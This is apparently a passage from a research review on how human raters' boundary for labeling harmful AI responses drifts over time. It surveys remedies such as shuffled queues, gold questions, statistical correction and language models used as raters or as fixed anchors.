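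For papers from 2019, the first annotator labeled none of the 143 uses in the first batch as annoying, and 4 of the 100 in the second. All four would fall in the second batch by chance only about 3% of the time, but with so many comparisons, one result like this isn't surprising.

Other audits cover parts of the problem. Chen and colleagues followed the same Chatbot Arena voters and held the models constant. Their analysis is the strongest evidence of drift in preference data, but it concerns judgments of quality, not harm. Mou and colleagues knew the order in which each person gave labels, but only for photographs. Ghafouri and colleagues measured inconsistency in PRISM and PluriHarms but did not test whether it had a direction over time.

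Ghafouri and colleagues also propose that, in future datasets, clients repeat items in different sessions to measure stability, include reworded versions of the same items to detect sensitivity to wording, and randomize the presentation to detect effects of order. They argue that even a small set of repeated items would be informative, which answers the objection that full testing costs too much. The sample-size example supports their argument for a large team but not for judging individual raters.

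Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk's protocol instead measures how a language model offers emotional support. It collects at least five responses to each of 200 prompts, including prompts about grief, loneliness and suicidal thoughts. The researchers plan to pilot it on three training stages of Tülu 3, an open model. A positive result would show that the measures detect differences in style, but not that raters caused those differences. The researchers also predict that longer exposure to distressing content increases raters' preference for unconditional validation, but testing this requires data that companies keep private.

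### Why removing inconsistent raters may bias the result

Analysts often remove unreliable raters before testing anything else, which in a drift audit can remove the evidence of drift. Suppose half of a team's raters hold steady and repeat 86% of their anchor labels, while the other half become 20 points stricter and repeat only 70%. A client who requires 80% consistency will remove everyone who drifted. An audit of the remaining raters will then find no shift, although the full team shifted by an average of 10 points and the drifted labels may already be in the training data.

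Removing annotators can also change the overall standard. In PluriHarms, the less consistent annotators gave lower harm scores, and Ghafouri and colleagues report that filtering them out flips the majority label for 18.6% of prompts. If a client starts filtering this way halfway through a project, the result can look like drift.

Running the drift tests on all raters first, then reporting the results with and without the inconsistent ones, is safer than excluding those raters at the start. Clear-cut items can help identify careless raters. Someone who marks bomb-making instructions as safe and cake recipes as harmful isn't paying attention. If a rater labels both correctly but flags more and more borderline medical advice, their concept of harm has probably broadened.

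## What keeps raters' boundary steady?

An audit finds drift only after it has affected the labels, so clients also need ways to prevent it. Asking raters to be consistent probably isn't enough, because students in experiments by Levari and colleagues widened their concept of blue despite warnings, instructions and prizes. Other remedies change the queue, the question raters answer or the finished labels. No known experiment has tested any of these over weeks of harm rating, and only two have direct evidence from hate speech labels.

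| Remedy | Source of the evidence | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Random item order | Hate speech labels (preliminary) | Raters keep switching topics |
| Fixed share of harmful items | Colors, faces, research proposals | Raters read more harmful material |
| Reference examples at both ends | Colors and shapes | Small |
| Gold questions | Medical images, relevance labels | A fifth to a third of all labels |
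| Breaks and shorter sessions | Colors, skin lesions | Paid time |
| Comparisons | Colors | More judgments, and no boundary |
| Structured labeling | General labeling tasks | Higher cost at the start |
| Statistical correction | Blood cells | Items with known answers |
| Language models as raters | Hate speech labels | The boundary depends on the model and the task design |

### Controlling what raters see

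Shuffling the items separately for each rater takes almost no effort and makes contrast effects largely cancel out across the dataset. Eckman and colleagues found signs of these effects in hate speech labels, but they compared two deliberate orders and didn't test shuffling as a remedy.

Shuffling responses within each month's batch doesn't correct for changes in raters' standards between months. If raters judge an old model's responses in March and a new model's in June, the client can hold back some of the March responses and mix them into the June queue, so that raters judge both models by the same standard. This delays some ratings, and raters can no longer work through one topic at a time, using that topic's rules.

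A client can also keep the share of harmful items constant. Students who saw a steady mix did not drift, whether they judged colors, faces or research proposals. Lyu and colleagues suggest that people who get no feedback still have a rough sense of how often they answer "yes". When targets become rarer, they may conclude that they have become too reluctant to say "yes" and start saying it more often. They would have no reason to make this adjustment when the share stays constant.

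To keep the share of harmful responses steady, the client needs a stock of responses already known to be harmful. If a model improves until only 5% of its responses are harmful, a batch of 1,000 contains 50 harmful ones. Restoring an earlier share of 20% means adding 188 harmful items, so raters read 19% more items and nearly five times as many harmful ones. Restoring a share of 50% would take 900 extra items. The client could instead use an automatic filter to remove harmless items, but raters would then never see the harmful responses that the filter misclassified as harmless.

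Reference examples at both ends of the scale should help by fixing the range, since Albrecht and Spektor report that more extreme members of the rare category reduced or removed the widening. Range-frequency theory suggests that a single example would help less. In the earlier illustration, a response with a severity of 40 had a perceived severity of 0.78 after a filter removed everything above 60. If a reference example at 100 restored the full range in the rater's mind, the perceived severity would still be 0.65, because most of the queue would be milder.

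Lyu and colleagues tested examples more directly and found that the effect of prevalence went in the same direction whether or not participants saw them. Clearly harmless and clearly harmful examples also don't show where the boundary between them lies, so a harm guideline needs borderline examples too.

### Gold questions

Gold questions with feedback give raters an outside standard, but they can push the boundary the other way, because people who get feedback tend to miss rare targets. This may be worse when the gold set has the same share of harmful items as the queue. In the field experiment by Epping and colleagues, users missed more cancerous cells when the share of cancerous cells in the gold images matched the queue than when half the gold images were cancerous.

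Even with matched gold questions, nine users still missed 28% of the cancerous cells when their yes-or-no answers were combined. Image classifiers trained on those labels missed 24%, so most of the bias passed to the models.

Epping and colleagues recommend two separate sets of gold questions. One matches the queue and measures how well raters are doing. The other gives raters feedback, and the client chooses its share of positive items to counteract known biases. *The Challenge of Variable Effort Crowdsourcing and How Visible Gold Can Help* (2021) cites an earlier study in which workers sorted items by relevance, and an even mix of labels in the gold set gave the best results for both individual workers and majority votes.

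An even mix could also move the boundary too far. In Wolfe's skin-lesion study, feedback on an even mix made users more inclined to see melanoma. He reasons that some proportion of melanomas must leave the boundary unchanged, but he didn't identify it. The right proportion might be different for harm rating.

Gold questions take up a considerable share of raters' work. *The Challenge of Variable Effort Crowdsourcing* gave workers one gold question for every four ordinary ones, so a fifth of their labels went to items with known answers. In the blood-cell experiment, a third did. Someone also has to decide the right answers, which is harder for harm than for cells, and raters will learn any mistakes in those answers from the feedback.

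Lyu and colleagues discuss a less demanding option, a single block of common targets with feedback before a long stretch of rare ones. Wolfe's finding that the influence of feedback lasts for days makes it more plausible that this would work. Lyu and colleagues also describe an experiment in which researchers falsely told participants that they had missed targets. The participants then found more targets but raised more false alarms. Lyu and colleagues doubt that such deception would keep working, and it raises an obvious ethical problem.

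### Breaks and shorter sessions

Breaks might let the influence of recent items fade, but when Levari and colleagues allowed students to rest after every 50 dots, the students' concept of blue still widened. The breaks were optional, so this is not a proper test of whether breaks help, but it gives no reason to expect much from short ones.

Shorter sessions have similar limits, because feedback on just 80 images had a lasting influence in Wolfe's study.

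Breaks probably help more with tiredness, which can reduce raters' sensitivity as well as shift their boundary. Ten minutes of paid breaks per hour would use a sixth of the labeling budget. There are good reasons to give paid breaks to people who read distressing material, even if the breaks don't improve the data.

### Comparing and grouping

Raters don't need a boundary between harmful and harmless if they are asked only which of two responses is more harmful. The context may still affect how different the responses seem. Mühlbauer found this effect with colors, which is the closest evidence on comparisons.

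Comparisons also take more work. Ranking 1,000 responses generally takes at least about 8,500 comparisons, and the ranking still doesn't show where harm begins. A client could reduce the work by ranking 15 reference responses in advance and marking the harm boundary between two of them. A rater could then place any new response among the 15 with four comparisons, starting with the middle one and halving the remaining range each time. The client would set the boundary instead of the rater, but each item would need four judgments rather than one.

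Structured labeling keeps the ordinary labels but lets raters group similar doubtful cases. According to lecture slides from the University of Washington, grouping and tagging items makes a rater's decisions visible, and moving, merging or splitting the groups helps the rater revise those decisions. In the earlier example, a rater passed 20 responses about mixing cleaning products before learning that such responses needed a warning. If those 20 were in one group, the rater could relabel them all at once without searching the queue.

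Kulesza and colleagues developed two versions of structured labeling, in which people sort items into groups, and ran five experiments, including a controlled laboratory study. People labeled more consistently with structured labeling than with an ordinary tool. But they were refining their own concepts, while harm raters are supposed to apply the client's. In a harm project, raters could form the groups and the client could decide how to label each one.

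Chang and colleagues extended the idea to crowds with Revolt, a system for projects whose guidelines are incomplete or ambiguous. It produced high-quality labels without guidelines, but cost more than traditional crowdsourcing. Chang and colleagues argue that its groups of items justify the extra cost, because a client can reuse them to move the boundary without collecting new data. Versions in which workers collaborated were more accurate and cheaper than those without collaboration.

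Neither system's results concern harm labels or changes in prevalence. Groups should work best when doubtful cases differ in kind, such as fasting advice or jokes about drunk driving. They would help less with differences of degree, because instructions can become slightly more detailed from one response to the next, with no natural place to split the group.

### Correcting the labels afterwards

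If drift can't be prevented, a client can try to remove it from the finished labels. Epping and colleagues had some users give the chance that a cell was cancerous, on a slider, instead of answering yes or no. They then corrected the answers with the formula

log odds of corrected chance = a × log odds of original chance + b

where a stretches or compresses the answers and b moves them all up or down. The gold questions supply the values of a and b, because their true answers are known.

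When 20% of the gold images were cancerous, correcting each user separately raised the share of cancerous cells that individuals missed from 35–40% to about 60%. Epping and colleagues note that each user saw only a modest number of gold images, which makes the estimates unstable. Another likely reason is that when few cells are cancerous, a realistic estimate of the chance that a doubtful cell is cancerous is below 50%, so the cell is classed as "normal".

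Correcting the averaged answers worked much better. After the individual corrections, nine users' average answers were still far too low. When their average put the chance of cancer between 29% and 43%, about 75% of the images were cancerous. With a at 1 and b at 1.7, the formula turns an answer of 36% into 75%. A second correction, applied to the averages, cut missed cancerous cells to about 9%, while about 3% of normal cells were wrongly flagged.

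Known answers are again hard to find for harm labels. A client would also have to estimate a and b separately for each period, since one correction for the whole project would average the standards of March and June. The formula can move a boundary but can't restore lost sensitivity, because it never changes the order of the items. The statistical models researchers have applied to hate speech correct for differences in strictness between raters, which is related to drift but not the same problem.

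### Replacing raters with language models

Language models don't get tired, and a model that judges each item in a separate request has no memory of earlier items, so a run of mild ones can't affect it. These are good reasons to expect models to hold a steadier boundary than human raters, and in one sense they do.

Reiter, Kern and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable but Design-Sensitive*, had seven models label the 3,000 tweets from the earlier experiment on annotation forms. Each model worked under 12 task designs, which combined three choices:

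- whether the model judged hate speech and offensive language in separate requests or together, and in which order
- whether it saw one tweet at a time or six
- whether it also had to state its confidence

The definitions stayed the same throughout. Each model labeled every tweet three times under each design, for a total of nearly 756,000 labels per category.

| Comparison | Median agreement (kappa) |
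|---|---|
| Same model, same design, repeated | 0.91 |
| Same model, different design | 0.76 |
| Model and the majority of human annotators | 0.54 |

A client who tested a model only by repeating the task would therefore overestimate how stable its labels are. One small model, Llama 3.1 8B, was inconsistent even when the design stayed the same, with kappas as low as 0.19.

The same design change could push different models in opposite directions. The next table shows the average change, in percentage points, in the share of tweets labeled hate speech for three of the models.

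| Change in design | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-5.4 | Mistral Large 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both questions together, offensive language first | −5.5 | +1.4 | +11.7 |
| Six tweets at a time | −3.3 | +3.6 | +8.8 |
| Confidence requested | +2.0 | −1.5 | +1.3 |

Switching models had an even larger effect. Averaged across the designs, GPT-5.4 labeled 18.6% of the tweets hate speech and GPT-4o-mini labeled 39.8%. If the tweets' apparent hatefulness follows a single bell curve, this difference amounts to a boundary shift of about 0.63 standard deviations. The form changes that Kern and colleagues tested on people shifted it by at most 0.19. Across all combinations of model and design, the hate speech share ranged from 14.5% to 53.0%.

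The models were also more sensitive to design than people were. The standard deviation of the hate speech share across designs was 5.1 points for the models and 2.7 points for people, excluding the designs that asked for confidence, which the human annotators never had to state. This comparison is rough because the two sets of designs weren't identical. Tests on people also can't predict how a model will react, since asking both questions together lowered the share that people called offensive by 6.0 points but raised the models' share by 2.7 points.

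Filtering out labels with low stated confidence doesn't solve the problem. The models' stated confidence matched how often they would repeat a label much better than how often people would agree with it. Their confidence also depended on the task design, falling by an average of 6.6 points for offensive language when they received the same tweets in groups of six.

The experiment left out Claude and Gemini models, didn't vary the wording of the prompt and took place in a single period. Newer models may be less sensitive. Reiter and colleagues also point out that a provider can change a model without changing how customers access it, which their experiment couldn't measure. If a client replaces raters with a model, the boundary may therefore stay fixed until an update and then change suddenly, rather than drift gradually.

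### Anchoring raters with language models

A model may be more useful as a fixed point of comparison. Reiter and colleagues suggest that comparisons over time are safer when the model and the design stay the same, provided that the design affects both periods equally. If raters flag 28% of responses in March and 45% in June, while an unchanged model flags 30% in both months, the raters have probably become stricter. If the model's share also rises, the responses have probably become more harmful. The check fails if the new responses contain a kind of harm that the model doesn't flag, or if the model wrongly flags them because of their style.

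This kind of check is cheap. Labeling 3,000 tweets three times, one tweet at a time, cost $12.33 with GPT-5.4 and $0.73 with GPT-4o-mini, and showing six at a time cut the cost by about three-quarters. A client can afford to run at least two designs, as Reiter and colleagues recommend, and see whether they give the same answer. The client should also record the model version, prompt, settings and date.

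Raters shouldn't see the model's labels before giving their own. Beck found that people were less likely to correct labels presented as AI-generated when a correction took extra work. Raters who accepted most of a model's suggestions would agree with one another and look steady, but they would be applying the model's boundary. An update to the model could then shift the boundary for all of them at once.
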